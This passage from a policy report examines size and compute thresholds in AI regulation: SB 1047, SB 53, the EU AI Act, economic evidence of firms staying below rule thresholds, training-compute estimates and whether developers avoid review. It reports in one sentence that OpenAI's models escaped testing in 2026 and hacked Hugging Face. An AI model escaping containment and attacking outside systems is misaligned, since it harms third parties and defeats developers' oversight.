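The American exemption probably adds little to these motives. A Chinese company could already ignore a voluntary American review. Publishing weights also did not protect Moonshot from hostility in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation within days of Kimi K3's debut.

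### California's SB 1047

In 2024, open-weight developers fought hardest against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have covered them. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In its final form, the bill required developers to test such a model before release and take reasonable care that it would not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not.

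Developers particularly feared the bill's shutdown clause, which required them to be able to switch a model off completely. Its early wording could be read to include copies on other people's computers, which developers cannot switch off once they have published a model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone else might shut it down.

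The clause on derivatives was the more serious problem because it required developers to guard against harm from altered versions of their models as well as from the originals. Someone could download the weights, train away the refusals for a small sum and use the result in an attack, and a court might then ask whether the original developer had been careful enough. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, wrote to Wiener that the bill would deter innovation and endanger the open models that small businesses rely on. Arun Rao, a product manager at Meta, predicted on social media that the bill would end open source in California and drive companies away.

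These statements were mostly predictions about the industry, and Meta did not commit to withholding a particular model if the bill passed. A company fighting a bill also has an incentive to predict the worst, so its predictions are poor evidence of what it would do.

Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open models and that developers could already face lawsuits under ordinary negligence law. He also narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which fully answered that complaint. Under another change, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would take over responsibility for the new version. Later amendments removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, dropped a proposed new agency, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care.

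The $10 million threshold helped people who fine-tune models more than those who publish them. The original developer remained responsible for versions fine-tuned for less than that amount, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less. Because the bill required only reasonable care, a developer who had tested well might have won in court. But nobody knew what care a court would expect from a company that had published a dangerous model knowing that others could remove its safeguards. This uncertainty would have affected the most capable open models most, which was arguably the bill's purpose.

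Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. Because the bill never became law, nobody can check the developers' predictions against their behaviour.

During the dispute, in July 2024, Meta released its largest Llama model yet, along with a manifesto by Zuckerberg in favour of open source. TIME noted that advocates of open models saw some proposed AI laws as a threat. The release doesn't prove that Meta was bluffing, because the bill was not in force and would not have covered the model, which was trained with too few operations (about 3.8 × 10^25).

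Events after the veto fit the developers' argument less well. Meta had predicted that liability for misuse would make it retreat from open weights. After SB 1047 was vetoed, no American law imposed the kind of liability Meta had feared, yet within two years the company launched its first fully closed model. This was its most important retreat from open weights, and it came for reasons of safety and business.

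### Open weights under the present rules

California's later law, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and the responsibility for derivatives. Muse Spark Open may fall outside the law's strictest provisions, because a model of that design would need about 400 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26 operations, by the same rule of thumb. Its release therefore can't show that the law is harmless to open models. Still, a duty to publish a report gives a company far less reason to hold back than the threat of a lawsuit over someone else's attack.

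Europe is a better test because its threshold is lower and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. In the following months, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which the Dutch company Nebius hosts, and the French developer Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, according to Kitson. Meta and Mistral published these large models in Europe even though open weights would not exempt them from the main duties if regulators judged the models a systemic risk.

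European regulators have not yet shown how they would treat a developer if someone else altered and misused its published model. If the Commission fined a developer for harm done with a downloaded copy, that would support the fear, raised in the fight over SB 1047, that developers would be held liable for what others do with their open models.

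## What do companies do when a rule applies only above a certain size?

Companies often stay below the size at which a rule starts to apply, but some only appear to. Thousands of French firms seem to stop growing at 49 employees, but most of that pattern disappears when researchers count workers from payroll records. American banks slowed their lending as they neared a size that would bring costly regulation. The chipmaker Nvidia twice designed new products to stay within American export limits.

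### How to measure bunching

To measure the bunching of firms below the size threshold of a costly rule, or the shortage of firms above it, researchers need to know how many firms of each size would exist without the rule. They can't observe this, so they estimate it from firms far from the threshold, which the rule should hardly affect.

The researcher sorts firms into groups by size, sets aside the groups near the line and fits a smooth curve through the rest. The curve then gives an expected number of firms for each group near the line. If c is the actual number in a group and ĉ is the expected number, the excess below the line (B) and the shortfall above it (M) are

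B = Σ(c − ĉ), added up over the groups just below the line

M = Σ(ĉ − c), added up over the groups just above it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every factory with 100 or more machines needs a yearly inspection.

| Machines | Expected factories | Actual factories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| 95–99 | 90 | 141 | +51 |
| 100–104 | 80 | 40 | −40 |
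| 105–109 | 70 | 55 | −15 |
| 110–114 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Here B and M are both 55. Without the rule, 150 factories would have had between 100 and 109 machines, so 55 of those 150, or about 37%, stayed below the line to avoid inspection. In real data B and M are rarely equal, because some firms close and the curve is only an estimate.

The width of the gap also gives a rough estimate of the rule's cost. The largest factories that held back stopped at 99 machines when they would otherwise have had about 109. Their owners gave up the profit from about ten machines, so they must expect an inspection to cost at least that much.

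The method works only with a lot of firms. If the curve predicted only three factories in the 95–99 group, five or more would turn up by chance nearly one time in five. Firms also have to know the threshold and be able to choose their size fairly exactly, so a secret threshold, such as the classified American benchmark, would produce no cluster.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), form a health and safety committee and share some of its profits with workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect of these rules using tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main results are for the roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

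In most countries the number of firms falls steadily with size, following a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. France had more firms with about 46 to 49 employees than this pattern implies, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that, the straight line resumed at a lower level.

Garicano and colleagues estimated from this shape that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The jump in cost at the fiftieth worker was only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, and most of the burden came from costs that rose with each further employee. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could only partly adjust and 1.3% if wages were fully flexible.

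Firms also seemed to avoid crossing the threshold. About 12% stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47. Just below the threshold, yearly hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, which suggests that some firms used overtime to put off hiring.

But employers supplied the headcounts in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated them from social security records, which list each employee's start date, end date and hours. The peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Unlike honest mistakes, the errors tended to bring the declared headcount to 49. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

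The headcount on a firm's tax return did not generally affect its tax bill, so declaring a false number carried almost no risk. A false number was useful because unions and employees could look up the declared headcount but could not get the figures needed to calculate the legal one. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the real workforce reached 50. A firm could therefore employ 55 people, declare 49 and probably never set up a council.

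Firms that declared just under 50 employees earned about €1,100 more profit per employee than those that declared 50 or more, or €55,000 for a firm of that size. Askenazy and colleagues calculate that works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of that €55,000. Enforcement was also slow. In one case, workers went to court in 2009 over profit-sharing for 2005, and France's highest civil court did not rule until 2017. The dispute was partly about whether the firm had 50.31 or 49.98 employees in November 2004.

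Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, because employers risked fines and prison and the state had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also found a break at 50 in social security data, though it was fainter. The evidence from the convenient errors and the works councils makes misreporting the better explanation for the peak at 49, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect on real growth, spread over a wider range of sizes.

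Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, studied whether French firms stay below 50 employees to avoid the rules that apply from that size. They did the study for France Stratégie, a government policy institute. In the 2018 tax filings, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and only 537 declared 50, but the verified social security data showed no marked cluster just below 50. They then fitted a straight line to the data, leaving out firms with 30 to 70 employees, and found an average of about 4,370 more firms than expected with 30 to 49 employees from 2015 to 2022. If all the extra firms had crossed the threshold in 2018, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees.

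Growth rates also suggest that some firms avoid reaching 50 employees. Between 2015 and 2018, 39% of firms with 46 to 49 employees grew to 50 or more, while 48% of those with 56 to 59 reached 60. But a rule that starts at 50 doesn't easily explain an excess of firms that begins at 30, and other economic forces can also affect the size distribution. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest.

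A company could also stay below the 50-employee line by splitting into two firms of 30 employees each. Neither study found much sign of this. Garicano and colleagues saw the break among stand-alone firms as well as subsidiaries, and saw no wave of new firms just below 50. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that independent firms near the line were no more likely to become part of a group than the general trend would suggest. French law can count the staff of closely linked companies together, which makes splitting less useful. Firms near the line did not turn to interns and apprentices either, though the data could not show whether they outsourced more work.

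Studies of labour rules in Italy, Portugal and India have found that firms just below a size threshold grow more slowly, but that the distribution of firm sizes shows little visible change. Firms may respond very little, or the data may be too rough to show a response. When Garicano and colleagues increased the measurement error in their model from 0.15 to 0.5, the bulge of firms just below the threshold became almost impossible to see, although the simulated firms avoided the rule as much as before.

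### Banks that slowed down

A French manufacturer could leave a worker off a tax form much more easily than a bank could hide assets from its supervisors, so a bank usually has to limit its business to stay below a size threshold.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set several size thresholds for American banks. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets faced examinations by the consumer finance regulator, a cap on the fees it earned from card payments, and yearly stress tests, according to a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016). A bank with more than $50 billion also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements and write a plan for how it would be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

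Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found from share prices that investors expected the law to cost banks more if they were above its size thresholds. They also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks did, and charged higher interest rates on some loans. A bank that wants to stay below a threshold has good reason to charge more, since it can turn away its least profitable borrowers, and it may also be saving its remaining room for the loans that earn the most.

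This was a real change, and borrowers paid for part of it. Liberty Street Economics also notes many anecdotes of banks that stayed below $10 billion until they could cross the threshold with a big merger. That makes sense if much of the cost comes at once, because a $15 billion bank can spread it over more business than a $10.1 billion bank.

The size of the cluster can also be used to check companies' claims about what a rule costs them. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimated the costs of Dodd-Frank from how far banks went to stay below its size thresholds. It found that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. The banks' behavior is better evidence than their complaints because they lose money by turning away loans but have nothing to lose by exaggerating a burden.

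### Listed companies and the $75 million line

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies listed on American stock exchanges assess their internal financial controls and have auditors check them. Between 2003 and 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission postponed these duties for companies with a "public float" below $75 million. The float is the market value of the shares not held by executives and other insiders.

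Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) report in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that some companies with an incentive to stay below that threshold did so. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held and published more bad news. Only investing less clearly makes the business itself smaller. If insiders buy shares from outsiders, the float falls but the factories and staff stay the same. A company can also borrow money instead of selling new shares, but this is risky for small firms that already have a lot of debt, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016).

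Staying below the exemption lines may not have saved companies much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies above the lines spent 19% more on compliance than those below, but its sample of 96 was too small to represent all listed companies. A company could still benefit without staying small forever, because each extra year it spent below $75 million while the postponements lasted was another year without the new audit.

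### Mergers that nobody had to report

Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the antitrust authorities before completing it. In 2001 an amendment raised the minimum size for notification to $50 million, several times its old level. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change to study what companies do when a review no longer applies to them.

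Wollmann compared mergers that had just become exempt from reporting with larger ones that still had to be reported, and mergers between competitors, which the authorities are most likely to oppose, with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. A general boom in deals would have raised all the groups together. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. Over the following ten years, the change concentrated more than $50 billion of American output among fewer companies, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

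These companies went ahead with deals that they would previously have thought too risky, without having to shrink anything. A search for deals priced at $49 million could have missed most of them, so an exemption can change behaviour a lot without producing a cluster of deals just below the threshold. The main deterrent had been the fear that officials would read the notification and oppose the merger, rather than the paperwork.

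A rise in mergers does not prove that customers suffered, as Stapp (2019) notes in the title of *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. Exempt mergers there almost completely escaped enforcement, and they reduced both local competition and the quality of care. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* puts the benefit of reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 at about $2 billion and the cost at $10 million. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far for it, so mergers probably do more harm there than in most industries.

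### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Nvidia's response to American export controls is the closest case to AI models, because the controls set a technical limit and Nvidia could redesign its product.

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering a chip only if it crossed two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

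The A100 scored 4,992 on the first test and exactly 600 on the second. A chip needed a licence only if it failed both tests, so Nvidia had to lower only one score. It kept the processing power and cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia announced the resulting chip, the A800, in November 2022, a month after the rule. It had begun production even earlier, because the August letter had given it a head start. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, and sold the slower version as the H800.

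The cause is unusually clear here because Nvidia already had the faster chips, kept selling them elsewhere, and had no commercial reason to offer Chinese customers a worse version.

Slower links between chips matter when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips must keep exchanging results. They matter much less when a few chips run a finished model. Even in training, engineers could work around much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote its software to keep the chips busy while data moved between them. The slower links made the A800 and H800 different products, but they did little to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, which was the purpose of the rule.

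The Commerce Department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test for link speed, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under the controls. The A800, which had been on sale for less than a year, and the H800 now both needed a licence. The department also added lower limits that took account of a chip's processing power relative to its area, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones.

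Nvidia then designed the H20. One of the new thresholds was 2,400 on the scale for processing power, and the H20 scored 2,368, just over 1% below it. This time, staying under the threshold required a large cut, which left the H20 with only about 15% of the H100's processing power. Nvidia kept the fast links, which the rule no longer limited, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 had, which made it good at running finished models.

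In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025. Nvidia then recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, though the government later let sales resume.

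### What makes avoidance large

How strongly companies respond depends a good deal on how much the burden jumps at the line, and banking provides a fairly direct test. In 2019 American regulators replaced the single category of large banks above $50 billion with four categories, each of which added a smaller set of requirements. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), which covers 2016 to 2023, found that banks bunched less below the line after the change. Nvidia faced about the largest jump possible, since above the line it needed a licence it had little hope of getting. In France the estimated jump was a fraction of one salary, and the real response was correspondingly mild.

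How much a company must do or give up to stay below the threshold matters just as much. Leaving one worker off a form takes almost no effort, and a great many French employers did it. Nvidia could slow the links on a chip it had already designed. A bank has to give up loans, and a manufacturer that really stops at 49 employees gives up orders. Companies will usually try an easy change on paper first if one is available, so a rule's effect depends on whether anyone checks the number it relies on. A rule that applies only when a product meets two tests, like the 2022 chip rule, is even easier to avoid, because the company can choose whichever feature is cheaper to change.

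Companies also respond more when they expect a limit to last, because designing a product to fit just below it pays off only if there is time to sell the product. Nvidia had less than a year to sell the A800, yet it still thought the H20 worth building, so the chance of a change doesn't stop avoidance when the market is large enough. Changing a published limit unexpectedly may even cause waste on both sides, as it did with the unsold H20s.

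France also tried to soften its threshold. Since 2020, the duties have applied to a firm only after five consecutive years at or above it. In the 2017 tax filings, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. By 2022, the figure was 52. But the rise began before the change took effect, and firms had started to receive an official headcount in 2018, which may have led them to report more honestly. In the verified data, which is better evidence of real behaviour, the excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees did not shrink.

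A simple size threshold is objective and transparent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says of bank rules, though it can create a sudden jump in requirements. Companies can see whether they have to comply, and those that don't want to can also see how far they would have to shrink. Regulators can reduce the temptation to shrink by choosing a measure that companies can't change without also reducing the risk. A bank with fewer assets would do less damage if it failed, but a chip with slower links to other chips could still train a powerful model.

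## Do AI developers keep their models below the thresholds?

No AI developer is known to have shrunk a model to stay below a compute threshold, although Nvidia did slow its chips to stay within export limits. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but better training methods are a simpler explanation than deliberate avoidance. The thresholds now miss strong models even when developers aren't trying to avoid them, and a company can keep its strongest model for its own use, where duties tied to release don't apply.

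### How to estimate training compute

Anyone who knows a model's number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in its training data (D) can estimate its training compute (C):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A dense model uses all its parameters to predict each token, performing about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

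Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure that Epoch AI lists. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 38% of California's. Meta could have stayed below the EU threshold by stopping training after 4.1 trillion tokens, or by roughly halving both the model and its training data. A model of the same size would have needed more than 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

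The other method is to count chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks, though real training takes longer because the chips never run at full capacity. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without seeing the model, which is one reason Heim and Koessler prefer compute to other triggers. A developer can also make it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's abilities.

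### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. They may also have an existing model write synthetic data for the new one to learn from. A finished model can use more computing on each answer by reasoning at length or trying several solutions.

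In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

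Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on that gap between operations and ability in December 2026. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but the formula alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

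### The legal gaps

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four ways a developer can get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The developer can keep fine-tuning a model that started below the threshold. It can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. It can train a small model, enlarge it and continue training. Or it can use less compute for training and more for each answer.

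| Method | Saving in training compute | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Little, unless fine-tuning is large | Counted | Counted |
| Teaching from a larger model | Up to about 10 times | Counts synthetic data; silent on the teacher's own training | Silent on the teacher's own training |
| Enlarging a smaller model | 20% to 76% | Counted, but the total is lower | Counted, but the total is lower |
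| More computing per answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer | Not counted | Not counted |

The savings are Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates, and they warn that the experiments behind them had other purposes.

Lawmakers have mostly closed the fine-tuning gap. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, a model's total compute includes what was used to improve it before deployment, such as through fine-tuning or generating synthetic data. California's definition includes compute used for reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. The EU is less strict when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the second company generally becomes the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that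 American regulators start counting fine-tuning at 15%.

Distillation is the most important remaining gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never sells it. The company then uses 10^24 operations to generate training data with the teacher and 8 × 10^24 to train a student model on that data. The student's total is 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, although training its teacher took 20 times the threshold. The recital covers generating the data but doesn't mention training the teacher. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

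The thresholds in Europe and California exclude the computing a model uses to answer questions. Few customers would pay hundreds of times more for an ordinary answer, so using far more computing per answer suits mass-market products badly. It suits a rare and valuable task much better, such as finding one flaw in an important piece of software.

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to get around because, for a given method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. They regard better methods as gradual progress in the field rather than circumvention. This argument is good if a developer has only one method, but weaker if it can choose between selling a large model and selling a smaller one distilled from it. But developers distil models anyway, because small models are cheaper to run, so a distilled model below a threshold is poor evidence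 that its developer wanted to avoid the rule.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably used more than 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative because the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

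Forecasters expected the number of models above 10^25 and above 10^26 to grow quickly. Epoch AI extended past trends to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research group GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the projection for 2027 was too high, since a leading developer needed less compute than outsiders had assumed.

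The counts are rough because most developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would put the model above the European threshold.

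Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

These data are not good enough for a convincing bunching test. Epoch AI gives training compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models, ranging from 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26. Bands would have to be about 10% wide to show a cluster beside a threshold, and covering that range would take about 40 of them, with fewer than one model per band on average. The estimates are also far less precise than the bands. The list leaves out models clearly below 10^25, where an excess would appear. And since training compute has grown about fourfold a year, the number of models near a threshold depends mostly on when the industry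 reached it.

Six of the 25 models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. This is only weak evidence against avoidance, because all six came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025.

Low training compute alone is weak evidence that a developer was avoiding a threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the same formula applied to its active parameters, but DeepSeek had few chips and so a strong reason to use less compute. Better evidence would be a record of a company planning a larger model and then shrinking it to stay below the threshold.

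### Anthropic's models below 10^26

The best new evidence on leading developers comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many used far fewer and that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models use, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

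In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations in training and that several of its Opus models used fewer. He also thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger model. If so, Opus 4.8's total might not include the operations used to train the larger model. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

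Avoidance is an unlikely explanation, mainly because Anthropic would gain little from it. In California, a large company must publish a safety framework once it has trained a single model above the state's threshold of 10^26. If Nesov is right about Fable, keeping an Opus model below that threshold would spare Anthropic only that model's transparency report. Anthropic already publishes a long technical report with its major models, and it had a public safety framework two years before California required one. In Europe, a model at 5 × 10^25 is still well above the threshold, so the European rules would apply even if Anthropic stayed under 10^26.

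The distance from the line also matters, because a company that wanted to avoid the rule while giving up as little performance as possible would train its models just below it, at about 9 × 10^25. Using far less would sacrifice performance for no legal benefit. Before California passed its law, most of Anthropic's models were also well below 10^26, though Claude Opus 4 may have been above it. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet range from 1.6 to 3.6 × 10^25. A federal reporting rule that President Biden introduced in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025 used the same 10^26 line, but these three models were too far below it to suggest that Anthropic was aiming just under it.

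Anthropic has even proposed a lower threshold, according to David Sacks, who complained in October 2026 that a bill written by the company was circulating in Congress and would treat models above 10^25 as frontier models (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A company keeping its models below 10^26 to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a threshold ten times lower. Sacks suspects that the threshold would eventually cover start-ups, which can bear the costs less easily than Anthropic can. That is a fair objection to the bill, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic is avoiding thresholds.

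Kaplan's own explanation, rapid progress in training methods, is consistent with all of this, but it would also make the thresholds less effective. By Nesov's rough estimate, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. A developer could then match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, and the next improvement would bring the total below it. The government pulled Fable 5 from the market in June 2026, but a year later there could be an equally capable model that California law does not count as a frontier model.

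In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025*, the California Legislature (2025) accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. But the state can't adjust the law's definitions quickly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust them by regulation as a concession to the bill's opponents. Instead, the California Department of Technology has to send recommendations to the Legislature, which would then have to pass another law. By contrast, the European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, though Parliament and the member states can object.

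### When the strongest model stays in the company

Kaplan's charts also include three models that Anthropic has not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model from November. These models show that a company's staff can have access to much stronger models than the public does. They are not evidence that developers are avoiding review, because a new model always spends some time in testing, and Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

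Most review rules barely apply to such a model. The American order sets its 30 days of government access before release to partners, so the period never starts if no release is planned. China's filing rules apply to public services. The EU's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market, and the Act's recitals exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A regulator might argue that teaching a commercial model is essential to providing it, but the text does not settle the question.

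In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the threshold, whether or not it sells the model. The state also requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public cannot see these summaries. The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model to others.

A review before release is unlikely to make a company withhold a good model. The leading developer in the earlier example still earned $435 million after waiting four weeks, and a model kept in-house earns nothing from sales. Withholding a model makes more sense if it is expensive to run and a smaller student model would sell nearly as well. The company could then use the large model for its own research and submit only the student, which may fall below the capability that triggers a review. Developers already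 had commercial reasons to do this, and a rule tied to release would strengthen them.

A model can do harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A check just before launch would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In November, state officials recommended independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If California adopted this recommendation, a company would gain much less by keeping a model in-house.

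### Holding back a skill, or some revenue

The American framework depends on what a model can do, so it covers a small but skilful model even if the model uses little compute. A developer might instead try to make the model worse at hacking, for example by leaving material on attacks out of the training data. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and programmers are among the best customers for these models, so the developer would have to give up a good part of what it sells. If it did remove the skill, the model would also be less dangerous, which is the purpose of the rule.

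Developers give up less by adding safeguards, which block hacking requests but leave the skill in the model. Safeguards may also keep a model out of review, depending on which version officials test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Officials who tested only Fable 5.2 could find much less hacking ability than they would in Mythos 5.2, even though a user who got past Fable's safeguards would have access to that ability.

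Developers could also release a weaker version first. The one good test of this is GPT-5.6, where OpenAI held the smaller Terra and Luna in the same preview as the larger Sol. It is unclear whether officials insisted on including them or OpenAI chose to. Either way, developers learned that a smaller model from the same family would not necessarily reach the public sooner.

The leading companies can't realistically avoid a revenue trigger. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, which lawmakers raised from $100 million while the bill was in progress, and no company would turn away hundreds of millions in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. Splitting the business wouldn't help, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. The trigger misses a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. Such a company could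 train a model with more than 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to work out.

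## How did review before sale change the launch of drugs and medical devices?

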